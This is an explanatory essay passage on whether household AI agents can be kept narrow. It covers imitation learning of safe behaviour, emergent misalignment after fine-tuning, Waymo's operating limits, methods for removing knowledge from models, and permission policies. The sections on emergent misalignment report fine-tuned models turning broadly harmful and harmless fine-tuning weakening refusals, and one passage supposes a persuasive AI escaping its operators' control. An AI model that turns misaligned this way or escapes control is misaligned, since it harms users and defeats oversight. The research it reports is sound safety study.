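| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |

The two agents' errors are in different units. For customer records, the error is the percentage of actions that didn't exactly match the teacher's. For the quadcopter, it is the squared difference from the teacher's action, divided by the squared size of that action and multiplied by 10,000. Undoing the multiplication and taking the square root gives a typical error on unseen tasks of about 12% and 14% of the size of the teacher's action for the students of the safe teachers, and about 5% for the student of the unsafe teacher.

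With customer records, the two students were almost equally good at new runs of familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the unsafe teacher's student did only about one percentage point worse than on familiar ones, while the safe teacher's student did more than nine points worse. A company that tested only familiar tasks would have missed this, and the family's summer of watching the robot has the same weakness.

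These numbers measure how closely the student copied its teacher, not whether it did harm. A drone could safely depart from its teacher's route by passing a forbidden cube on the other side. With customer records, only an exact match counted, so a correct warning in slightly different words would presumably have been scored as an error. That could explain part of the nine-point gap, since the safe teacher gave more warnings to copy. The researchers also had a program that could check whether an agent obeyed the seven rules. Counting broken rules would answer the family's question more directly than counting imitation errors.

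The student was also very small by current standards, and it had to infer the rules from examples because it never received them in writing. Its teacher did have the written rules, and the experiment relied on that teacher to apply them across all 30 tasks. A household agent built on a large general-purpose model would be more like the teacher. That should help, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow its rules, because the agents Hong and colleagues tested also had written rules and still broke them in a fifth or more of ordinary runs.

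### Why safe control can be harder to learn

Slutzky and colleagues also proved a theorem about a much simpler kind of agent. Suppose the robot looks after a greenhouse, and *x* is the number of degrees by which the greenhouse is too warm or too cold. An hour later, the deviation will be

next *x* = *A* × *x* + *B* × *u* + *w*,

where *u* is the robot's heating or venting and *w* is a disturbance, such as a draught from an open door. *A* is the share of the deviation that would remain if the robot did nothing. Each hour also adds a penalty of *Q* × *x*² + *R* × *u*². *Q* expresses how much the owner minds the wrong temperature, and *R* expresses how much heating and venting cost.

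In this model, the task is the value of *Q*. An owner who grows orchids would set it higher than one who grows cabbages. The robot's controller is a single number, *K*, which determines how strongly the robot corrects a deviation (*u* = −*K* × *x*). The best *K* for each *Q* depends on whether safety matters. The unsafe controller keeps the average penalty low when disturbances are random, while the safe controller keeps the penalty low under the worst disturbances of a given total size.

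A student sees the right *K* for some values of *Q* and has to work out the others. That is harder if a small change in the task can require a large change in the controller, because similar tasks are then a poor guide. The Lipschitz constant, written Lip, measures this sensitivity. It is the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task. In words, the theorem is that the safe controller's sensitivity is at least a certain coefficient times the unsafe controller's. For a system with many quantities to control, where *A*, *B* and *R* are matrices, the formula is

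Lip(*K* safe) ≥ *α*³ / [‖*A*‖ × (2 + 4 × ‖*B*‖² × ‖*R*⁻¹‖)] × Lip(*K* unsafe).

The double bars stand for the size of a matrix. The factor *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures the extent to which the matrices reach their extremes in the same direction. It equals 1 when there is only one quantity to control.

For the greenhouse with *B* = *R* = 1, the coefficient is 1/(6*A*). If *A* is 0.05, the coefficient is 3.3, so the safe controller is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task. If *A* is 0.2, the coefficient is 0.83, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the safe controller is more sensitive. The theorem's conditions also require *A* to be below about 0.26 here. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the greenhouse least needs a robot, because nearly all of the deviation disappears by itself within the hour.

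The true gap can be much larger than the guaranteed one. The greenhouse example can be solved exactly: the unsafe controller's sensitivity is *A*/(1 − *A*²) and the safe controller's is 1/(1 − *A*). The safe controller is therefore 1 + 1/*A* times as sensitive, which is 21 times when *A* is 0.05 and 6 times when *A* is 0.2. It is more sensitive because it has to handle a draught that keeps blowing the same way, whereas random draughts tend to cancel out.

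Even so, the safe rule for the greenhouse isn't hard to learn. As *Q* rises from zero, the best *K* rises in a straight line and then stays level, and a student could learn that from a handful of examples. High sensitivity makes learning difficult mainly when there are many quantities to control at once. The theorem covers only sensitivity, and Slutzky and colleagues rely on other research to connect sensitivity with difficulty learning.

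Simulations support the connection. One neural network was trained to learn the safe controller and another the unsafe one, using 64,000 training tasks on systems with ten quantities. On unseen tasks, the error was about 36% of the controller's size for the safe controller and about 4% for the unsafe one. In smaller simulated systems, the safe controller was consistently more sensitive than the unsafe one, including in systems that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

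Slutzky and colleagues want new training methods, perhaps ones that represent tasks and safety requirements in a way that simplifies the relationship between them. They don't conclude that people should build narrower agents, but until such methods exist, a maker can avoid the problem by selling a robot that does only the jobs the maker has tested.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's behaviour on many others, so a maker who fine-tunes a general model on gardening may not get a gardening-only robot.

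As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write code with security holes also behaved badly when asked about things unrelated to code. They called this "emergent misalignment". When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad bad behaviour largely disappeared. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect, which seems to depend on what the examples imply about the intentions of whoever wrote them.

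Other researchers have since found the same effect with different models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the replication most relevant to a household. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. A payments agent built this way might give bad advice about poisonous plants such as monkshood, as well as about mortgages.

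The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports the effect across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, but the scores shift substantially when a different judge marks the same answers or when researchers move the threshold for a bad one. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish misaligned answers from those of a model that has simply become less capable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could partly predict where its answers would go wrong.

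Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces it to a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to a kind of character and exist before any fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned made up to 45.4% of its behaviour misaligned. On this account, bad examples bring out a character that the model could already play, and it then does so whatever the subject.

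At first this looks like the opposite of what Slutzky and colleagues found, since bad behaviour spread easily to new tasks and careful behaviour didn't. But the two studies concern different things. Willingness to harm the user is a general disposition that can show up in any conversation. Knowing that a phone number needs ten digits, or that nobody should spray near a sandpit in a breeze, depends on the details of the task. A robot could have thoroughly good intentions and still not know what the safe way to spray is. (Defenders of general-purpose systems would reply that broad knowledge supplies some of those details.)

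Fine-tuning on pruning guides is unlikely to make a model malicious, because the guides don't imply that their writers wish anyone harm, but it might still weaken the model's safeguards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites earlier work in which even a small amount of harmless fine-tuning data made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. A gardening robot could therefore get better at tending roses but also become more willing to answer a harmful request, such as how to poison a neighbour's dog. Learning about roses also doesn't remove what the model knows about bank transfers, which would have to be removed separately. The maker should therefore repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, including tests unrelated to gardening.

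### Keeping a system within tested conditions

Makers of self-driving cars can't test every road in every kind of weather, so they specify the conditions in which a car may drive itself, called its operational design domain. As *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, a domain can cover road types, traffic, weather, light and the mapped area. It also limits the scenarios that testers have to consider, so they don't have to show that a car can drive in snow if its domain excludes snow.

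Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes the conditions in which its driverless taxis in California are designed to operate. Within a mapped area, they include every type of road, every speed limit, all hours, and all rain and fog. They exclude driverless trips when snow or ice is widespread on the road. A car that meets conditions outside these limits is designed to minimize risk, for instance by stopping somewhere safe. Waymo considers its technology highly transferable to new places, but still completes a thorough validation before it starts driverless service in a new area.

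This is a sensible response to doubts about transfer, but it only works if the tests cover everything the domain allows. Waymo had trouble with both rain and freeways in 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the company recalled 3,791 cars in the spring because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo responded by tightening its limits on driving in bad weather.

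Waymo began running robotaxis on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It paused freeway service in May 2026 after cars drove into construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June, and resumed freeway service in July. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission approved the passenger safety plan for a larger service area in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from freeways.

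The department acted after three of the cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway and a fourth tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that this happened despite an earlier restriction, and after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It filed another recall on November 19 and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

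Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the freeway incidents, and in its own data on 170 million miles of driving, its cars had far fewer crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. But the cars still had trouble with situations inside their declared domain, such as a freeway with workers in the closed lane or a road flooded on an ordinary rainy day, even though they do only one kind of task and Waymo tests them extensively. Safe behaviour can fail to carry over between situations within a single task, so limiting a system to a few tasks doesn't make testing complete.

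A declared domain also makes failures easier to contain. Once the freeways proved dangerous, Waymo could stop driving on them and keep carrying passengers on city streets. If a general-purpose agent mishandled one unusual request, its owner would find it much harder to tell which other requests it should stop accepting.

Software can check the limits while a machine works. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) describes a tool that translates a readable description of a domain into logic, so that a solver can check whether the current conditions lie inside it. Describing the domain is difficult, however. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often use machine learning precisely because they can't fully specify the conditions of use. The limits that engineers write for the whole system may also differ from the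 limits of the model's training data. For example, engineers may specify "daylight", but a robot's camera may work well at noon and badly in low winter sun.

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) proposes a framework for farm machines, and a garden robot could have a similar but smaller domain. It might work only inside the fence, in daylight, in light winds, above freezing, and with nobody within five metres. Outside those conditions, a program separate from the model would stop the blades. The maker could test the robot near each limit, such as at dusk or in a rising wind.

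This is harder to do for the payments agent, because the conditions that might confuse it are unusual bills and plausible lies, which a sensor can't measure as it can the wind. Its owner could restrict it to familiar payees and to amounts close to last year's, and have it pass everything else to a parent. A request to spray the apple tree is simpler to handle. The robot's maker has never tested spraying, so the sprayer stays locked and someone in the family has to do the job.

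## Can a capable system be kept ignorant of what its task does not need?

A lock on the sprayer stops the gardening robot from spraying the apple tree, but the robot's model still contains whatever it learned about sprays, poisons and bank transfers. Anyone who gets past the lock can use all of it. A more cautious maker would try to leave that knowledge out of the model.

A household robot can be kept ignorant of what its task does not need only if developers can separate that knowledge from what the task requires. There are good reasons to doubt that they can, although researchers have removed virology, medicine and Korean from language models while leaving most of the models' other knowledge intact. None of those experiments tried to remove finance, which is the knowledge a household would care about removing.

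### Red cars and blue cars

In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI with a limited task may need only limited abilities, and that this could make it safer. But he warns that a general system uses the same machinery to think about cars and planes, rather than a handcrafted module for each, so nobody can make it strong at one and weak at the other. He thinks a designer would first need a good picture of how the system works inside to know which abilities could be cleanly separated.

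The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar point in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*. An AI trained to drive red cars very well will also drive blue cars, so it is foolish to make a plan that depends on its being unable to. The page responds to people who suggested using a powerful AI only to persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI development, which seemed safe because the AI would "just talk". But to change a wary politician's mind, the AI would need to understand people in detail and predict how they would react to many possible remarks. It could use the same abilities on other problems, such as escaping its operators' control.

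To order seeds, a gardening robot picks a product, compares the price with its budget, fills in a form and confirms the payment. Paying the gas bill takes nearly the same steps, so a maker who wants a robot that can order seeds shouldn't expect it to be unable to pay bills.

This argument is strong for skills but much weaker for facts. Someone who can drive a car of any colour may still not know the way to Aberdeen. Superhuman persuasion is also an extreme case because, unlike pruning roses, it draws on nearly everything a system could learn about people.

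Yudkowsky also mentions a proposal to let an AI model other minds only in approved detail. An AI with a poor understanding of people would presumably be bad at manipulating them. But the gardening robot should be able to predict that a toddler will chase a ball into the flower bed, though it doesn't need to know what would persuade the toddler's parents to buy more fertiliser. It isn't clear that a developer could teach it the first without the second.

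### Starting with an empty learner

Drexler's bounded services, which he proposed in 2019, could have broad knowledge as long as their tasks were limited. A few years earlier, Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, had proposed controlling the knowledge itself. His idea was to separate the ability to learn from what a system has learned, and then to decide exactly what to teach it. It would work roughly like this:

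1. Take an AI system that is already good at improving other AI systems. Have it rewrite a learning system to be as small as possible, on the condition that the result can still learn new subjects well.
2. Teach copies of the small learner different specialities, using only chosen material and keeping a record of it.
3. If necessary, shrink each specialist again, so that it retains only what its job requires and perhaps loses the ability to learn more.
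4. Start every new job from the same saved state, so that the specialist keeps nothing from earlier jobs.

The "MDL" in the title stands for minimum description length, the measure of size in the first step. Facts take up a lot of space, and a good learner can acquire them later, so shrinking the system should remove them. Drexler's example is vocabulary. Infants can learn any language without starting with a word of it, and no amount of intelligence would let a system guess the contents of a dictionary of Chinese, English or Klingon.

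For the same reason, a robot couldn't work out the family's account number by thinking about roses. But it could work out other things, and Drexler admits that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer from informal knowledge of the world. A robot that buys seeds has already learned that people exchange money for goods and that shops have accounts, so it could easily arrive at the idea of paying someone else.

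Drexler proposed exploring this strategy but didn't test it. The strategy also assumes that AI systems are capable of rapid, open-ended improvement, and that one of them can do the shrinking. He points out that machine learning already separates knowledge from learning to some extent, because a network has a compact specification before anyone trains it. But an untrained network learns slowly. Today's language models learn to follow a request like "not so short this time" from the same huge collection of text that explains mortgages. Researchers who want a model to lack certain knowledge have therefore mostly worked on its training text.

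### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce language models that knew little about biology relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and used published, fairly harmless material as a stand-in for dangerous material.

The filter has two stages. In the first, a program searched every training document for key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. In the second, a small classifier can check the remaining documents and reject only those that are really about the subject. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. Even with the classifier, filtering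 used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The standard test can overstate what a model knows. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects were not noticeably lower.

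The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can fine-tune it on the missing material. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually gave way within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

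They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but it didn't restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. A firm that fine-tuned a filtered model on pruning guides would therefore be unlikely to bring those facts back by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many. Anyone who can run a hundred steps could probably run thousands, so they expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material. Their own collection and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. In finance this obstacle would hardly exist, because a thief can find a clear explanation of bank transfers on any bank's website.

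### One word at a time

Discarding whole documents is wasteful. A long guide to greenhouses might include one paragraph about financing a greenhouse with a loan, and the filter would have to discard the whole guide or keep that paragraph. Models can also learn from small fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

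Researchers tried to keep a model from learning medicine, while still letting it learn biology, by filtering individual tokens. A classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" could refer to an illness or a computer problem. The researchers then train the model without teaching it to predict the medical tokens, which they either leave in the text or replace with a blank marker.

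Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was trained with the medical tokens blanked out and predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering out whole documents instead was equivalent to reducing the computation by a factor of only about 30.

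On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology but not in other subjects. When they answered health questions in their own words, they often used medical terms but hardly ever used them correctly. For example, one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

This is some of the best evidence that areas of knowledge in a general model can be separated. The filter separated medicine from biology fairly well, even though the two share a lot of vocabulary and many ideas. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which is encouraging for its use on larger models.

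But those are small models, and so are the 6.9-billion-parameter ones in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material out of their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they judged whether it worked.

### Confining a subject to removable parts

A filter will miss some of the unwanted material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents (its recall), but that only 44% of the documents it rejected were hazardous (its precision).

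Suppose a filter for finance worked equally well on 100 million documents, of which 4 million were about finance. It would catch 3.92 million of those and miss 80,000. It would also reject about 5 million documents that weren't about finance, bringing the total rejected to about 8.9 million.

A different approach keeps all the documents but controls where in the model their contents end up. During training, each example produces a gradient, which indicates how to adjust every parameter to make the model's predictions slightly better. These adjustments normally apply to the whole network. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjustments from examples about one subject apply mainly to a reserved part of the network, which the developer can then delete.

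Shilov and colleagues developed a version they call selective gradient masking, or SGTM:

1. Reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject.
2. When an example carries a label for that subject, adjust only the reserved part.
3. When an example carries a label for something else, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. When an example has no label, train the whole network as usual.
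5. After training, set all the reserved parameters to zero.

In practice, most of what the network learns from unlabelled examples of the unwanted subject goes into the reserved part rather than spreading through the whole network. Once that part has begun to specialise, it responds most strongly to further examples on that subject and so gets most of the adjustment from them, even without a label.

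Shilov and colleagues measured this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one case, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.67% (965,000 divided by 144 million). With an ordinary filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabeled tokens.

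They also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which discarded only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They also compared it with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of the subject. They then fine-tuned each model until it was as good at biology as a model trained on all the articles.

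| How the model lost its biology | Fine-tuning steps to restore it | Biology tokens to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM was as hard to reverse as the strict filter but preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences. It slowed the learning of everything else by about 5% or 6%. The model was tiny by current standards, and biology made up 3.7% of its training text, probably a larger share than most genuinely dangerous subjects would.

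### One training run, several levels of knowledge

A company that made both household agents might want a gardening model without financial knowledge and a payments model with it. Training two models from scratch would cost about twice as much as training one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM that would produce both from a single training run.

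GRAM adds several small modules to each layer of a network, next to a large core that is always active. Text about a particular subject always trains that subject's module but only sometimes trains the core. On general text, the core trains by itself most of the time and occasionally with a randomly chosen module, so that it learns to work with or without one. The developer can switch off any of the modules when the model is in use.

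The GRAM model had 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each of the four modules can be on or off, which gives 16 combinations. Training a separate filtered model for each of five combinations takes five times as much computation as training GRAM, which came close to matching those five models. GRAM also kept working when several modules were on at once.

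GRAM's advantage over filtering was largest when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to reach the same performance on a subject:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to match this performance / all of the ordinary model's training

A ratio of 1 means the model is as good at the subject as the ordinary model. When only half the training text had labels, the ratio for excluded subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM.

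A model can get fairly good at predicting a virology paper just by learning English and the way scientists write, which no virology filter would remove, so even 0.60 may reflect less knowledge of virology than it seems to. Roland and colleagues suspect that this general knowledge accounts for most of a small model's performance on any subject, and that more of the improvement in larger models comes from learning the subject itself. This would explain why the gap between filtered and ordinary models widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the researchers trained each of the two largest sizes only once.

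Nobody knows yet whether this separation lasts through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Roland and colleagues also measured how well the model predicts text but did not test whether it can do anything harmful with what it learned.

### Removing knowledge after training

A pruning firm that starts with someone else's finished model is too late to use any of these methods. If the firm has the model's parameters, it can try unlearning, which means training the model further to make it worse at something. But unlearning mostly suppresses the model's knowledge without removing it.

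In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed with small models that training a model to stop displaying a capability can leave the capability in place. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model improved much faster because it had retained its knowledge of Korean.

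Lee and colleagues also trained a completely new network to copy the English-only model's outputs, a method called distillation. (Drexler used the word to mean shrinking a learner.) The new network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Developers often distil a large model into a smaller one to save money, and the researchers found that this can also keep unwanted knowledge out of the smaller model. If a developer first applies ordinary unlearning and then distils the result into a new network, the new network has much less hidden knowledge to recover.

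Another of their tests is closer to the household's problem because it involves overlapping skills. They tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. After the best of three unlearning methods, the model solved 80% of the addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems. Distillation then made the lost skills considerably harder to restore. But multiplication is repeated addition, so a more capable model that could add and follow a plan might still work out the answers.

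Distilling into an entirely new network costs a lot of computation. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues damage the old network instead of replacing it, and then repair it by distillation. They change each parameter as follows:

new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × *β* × random number

If *α* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.1, each parameter keeps 40% of its old value, and a random number multiplied by 0.06 is added to it. More damage removes more hidden knowledge but takes longer to repair. At its strongest, the method made the removed knowledge as hard to restore as retraining on perfectly filtered data did. It used 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining needed and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

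The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a general-purpose model from Google. The method slowed the return of hazardous knowledge, but scores on a broad test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods involved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A large developer could afford a longer repair, but a pruning firm probably couldn't.

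### Ignorance and refusal

Developers more often leave the knowledge in place and train the model to refuse certain requests, or use another program to block its answers. This takes fewer resources and is easier to adjust. A developer can offer the same model to the public with strict safeguards and to a trusted laboratory with looser ones. But anyone who finds the right wording can still get the knowledge out of the model. If the developer switches off a GRAM module instead, users can extract much less through clever wording. Roland and colleagues therefore argue that removing the ability gives stronger assurance than controlling the model's behaviour.

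A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still answer questions about it, wrongly. The model that called bone cysts bacteria should have declined to answer. A robot that knew nothing about weedkiller could make up a dose, and a family might use it.

An ignorant model therefore also needs to refuse, and Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to recognise questions about a subject it has never studied. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents did badly, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

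They suggest that the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is fairly easy. It would then have trouble with finer distinctions within the missing subject, and their filtered models did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. A robot trained this way might refuse to discuss chemicals at all, even when the family wants it to explain the warning on the bottle.

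Filtering also seems to be better at keeping facts out of a model than at changing its dispositions. When other researchers removed abusive and harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts to answer a question about virology, and that those facts come from a small share of its training documents. A model can be rude, or willing to help with something harmful, without knowing any particular fact. If so, removing every example of cruelty from the training data would not make a model kind.

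### Could a gardening robot be ignorant of finance?

Hazardous virology is a convenient subject to remove because it takes up a small part of the training text, has its own jargon, and is something a gardener never needs. Finance is harder to remove because it appears nearly everywhere, including in novels, divorce advice and seed catalogues. A list of banned words would work badly, because to a gardener a bank may be a slope, a stock is a scented flower and a hedge is usually a row of shrubs. A classifier that uses the surrounding text could handle most of these words, as it did with "virus".

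The larger difficulty is that the robot uses much of the same knowledge in the garden. It has to add up litres of water, spend no more than thirty pounds a month and plan a sequence of steps. Roland and colleagues warn that when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly. The experiments with medicine and biology suggest that a developer could remove a lot of specialised financial facts, so that the robot might not know what a bond is or how compound interest works. But it could probably still empty the account, which only requires filling in a form with a name, an account number and an amount.

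A filtered model can also use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions on hazardous biology, each based on the summary of a scientific paper, and tested their models with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary, because they could still read and reason about facts they lacked. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences held up when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the summary.

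For a household agent, a tool's description serves the same purpose as the summary. An agent with a payment tool typically receives an explanation of what the tool does and what information to enter. An agent that had never encountered the idea of a bank transfer would find everything it needed in that explanation. Without a payment tool or a login, it couldn't make the transfer even if it knew everything about banking.

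Web access weakens the limit further. O'Brien and colleagues say that the danger may be modest when a model has to look up harmful information, because a person could search for it without the model. This argument is somewhat reassuring if the worry is that a model will teach someone to make a weapon. It doesn't help the family much, because a thief needs the robot to make a bank transfer, not to explain one.

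The robot may also keep notes on what it has read. Drexler's fourth step would erase them by starting each job from the same saved state, but then the robot would forget that the roses by the gate had black spot last year. As a compromise, it could be allowed to store only a few fixed kinds of record, such as planting dates and diseases.

Limiting what a robot knows therefore does little more to protect money if the robot already has no access to the bank. Knowledge limits make more sense where the information is dangerous and the robot needs only a small, separate part of it. Monkshood doesn't qualify, because knowing that it is poisonous would help a poisoner but also helps to protect a toddler. Fertiliser might qualify, because a gardening model should know how much to give the tomatoes and how to store the bag safely, but doesn't need instructions for making a bomb from it. Those instructions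 are rare and specialised, rather like the material O'Brien and colleagues filtered out. The maker could leave them out of the training data and limit the robot's web access to the seed shop so that it couldn't look them up.

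## Can the right limits be written down?

Buying a bag of tomato feed is gardening, but it is also spending money. If the robot has to check when someone will be home for the delivery, it also needs the family's calendar. A policy has to allow some of these things and refuse others, and the word "gardening" is too vague to determine which ones.

The translation model that El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss has the same problem. They point out that if its task is as broad as "social media", ordinary encryption software should count as even more general-purpose. We can also describe the robot's purchase as "looking after the garden", "ordering feed" or "submitting a web form". A rule that allows whatever looks after the garden allows almost anything, and if web forms are allowed, the robot could make a bank transfer as well as order tomato feed.

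Human jobs are not precisely defined either. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite studies finding that what people do at work always goes beyond the prescribed task. People also know more than they can put into words, so even an excellent gardener might write a poor policy.

### Too tight and too loose

A policy can refuse an action the job needs, or allow one it doesn't. The week of requests and the three policies below are invented.

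The tight policy lets the robot use its blades and the valve and read the weather forecast. The middle one is meant to cover "anything in the garden", so it adds the seed shop, the hardware shop and the sprayer. The loose one has twelve permissions: the seven in the table, plus the sprayer, the family's email, its photos, the front-door lock and bank transfers.

| Request | Permission needed | Tight | Middle | Loose |
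|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mow the lawn | Blades | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Water the tomatoes | Valve | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Warn us if frost is due | Weather forecast | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Buy tomato feed | Seed shop | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Buy a hose connector | Hardware shop | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tell us what to pick before our holiday | Family calendar | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
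| Ask next door about the overhanging branch | Messages to neighbours | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Wrongful refusals | | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Needless permissions | | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The totals count all mistakes equally, but some do more harm than others. Refusing a hose connector means someone has to go to the shop, while a needless permission to make bank transfers could lose the family its savings. The middle policy's one needless permission, the sprayer, might also turn out to be necessary in September when the apple tree gets scab.

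A policy with exactly the seven permissions in the table would score zero on both counts, though nobody could have written it on Monday morning. Even that policy would allow more than each request needs, because a request uses one permission while the other six remain available. For example, while the robot reads a stranger's web page about tomato feed, it can also read the calendar and message next door.

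Changing a policy to reduce one kind of error often increases the other. Yan (2026) measured this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, using a program that sorts an agent's tools into categories such as spending and deleting with the help of a language model. Yan simulated a ban on each category in turn. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools in the banned category and wrongly stopped 4% of the other tools. When it referred doubtful cases to the user, the share of banned tools that could run without review fell to 11%, but needless interruptions rose to 7%.

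### Rules for a fixed job

If an agent has a fixed job, its developer can write the policy by hand. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework commissioned by the Australian government, discuss this for agents that deal with unknown people and unknown agents on the open internet. They think a locked-down scope suits straightforward jobs that a company has to do many times over, and that need a bit more flexibility than an ordinary program has. Their examples include:

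- a shop assistant that gives standard answers or helps customers choose from a catalogue
- an agent that turns claims and other documents into structured records
- a service agent that handles refund disputes and account changes.

The developer gives such agents so few tools that their permitted actions, taken together, can't cause serious harm. The agents follow the company's written procedures, and anything they pass to each other has to fit a fixed format. Some testers then attack the system by playing a hostile customer, while others take the place of the agent's model and try to break out of its limits.

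Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting agent is much less general, and they report no measurements of how well the approach works. The nearest evidence is Hong and colleagues' study of airline, car and hospital agents, in which program code could enforce about three-quarters of the written requirements.

A fixed policy can be wrong because the developer failed to foresee something, and some jobs are too complicated to foresee. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure the complexity of a specification by the length of the shortest program that could check whether a system meets it. They report that researchers conjecture this program would need more than a million lines for many tasks. Checking that a valve stays open for at most twenty minutes takes one line, but nobody knows how to write a program that checks whether a garden looks nice.

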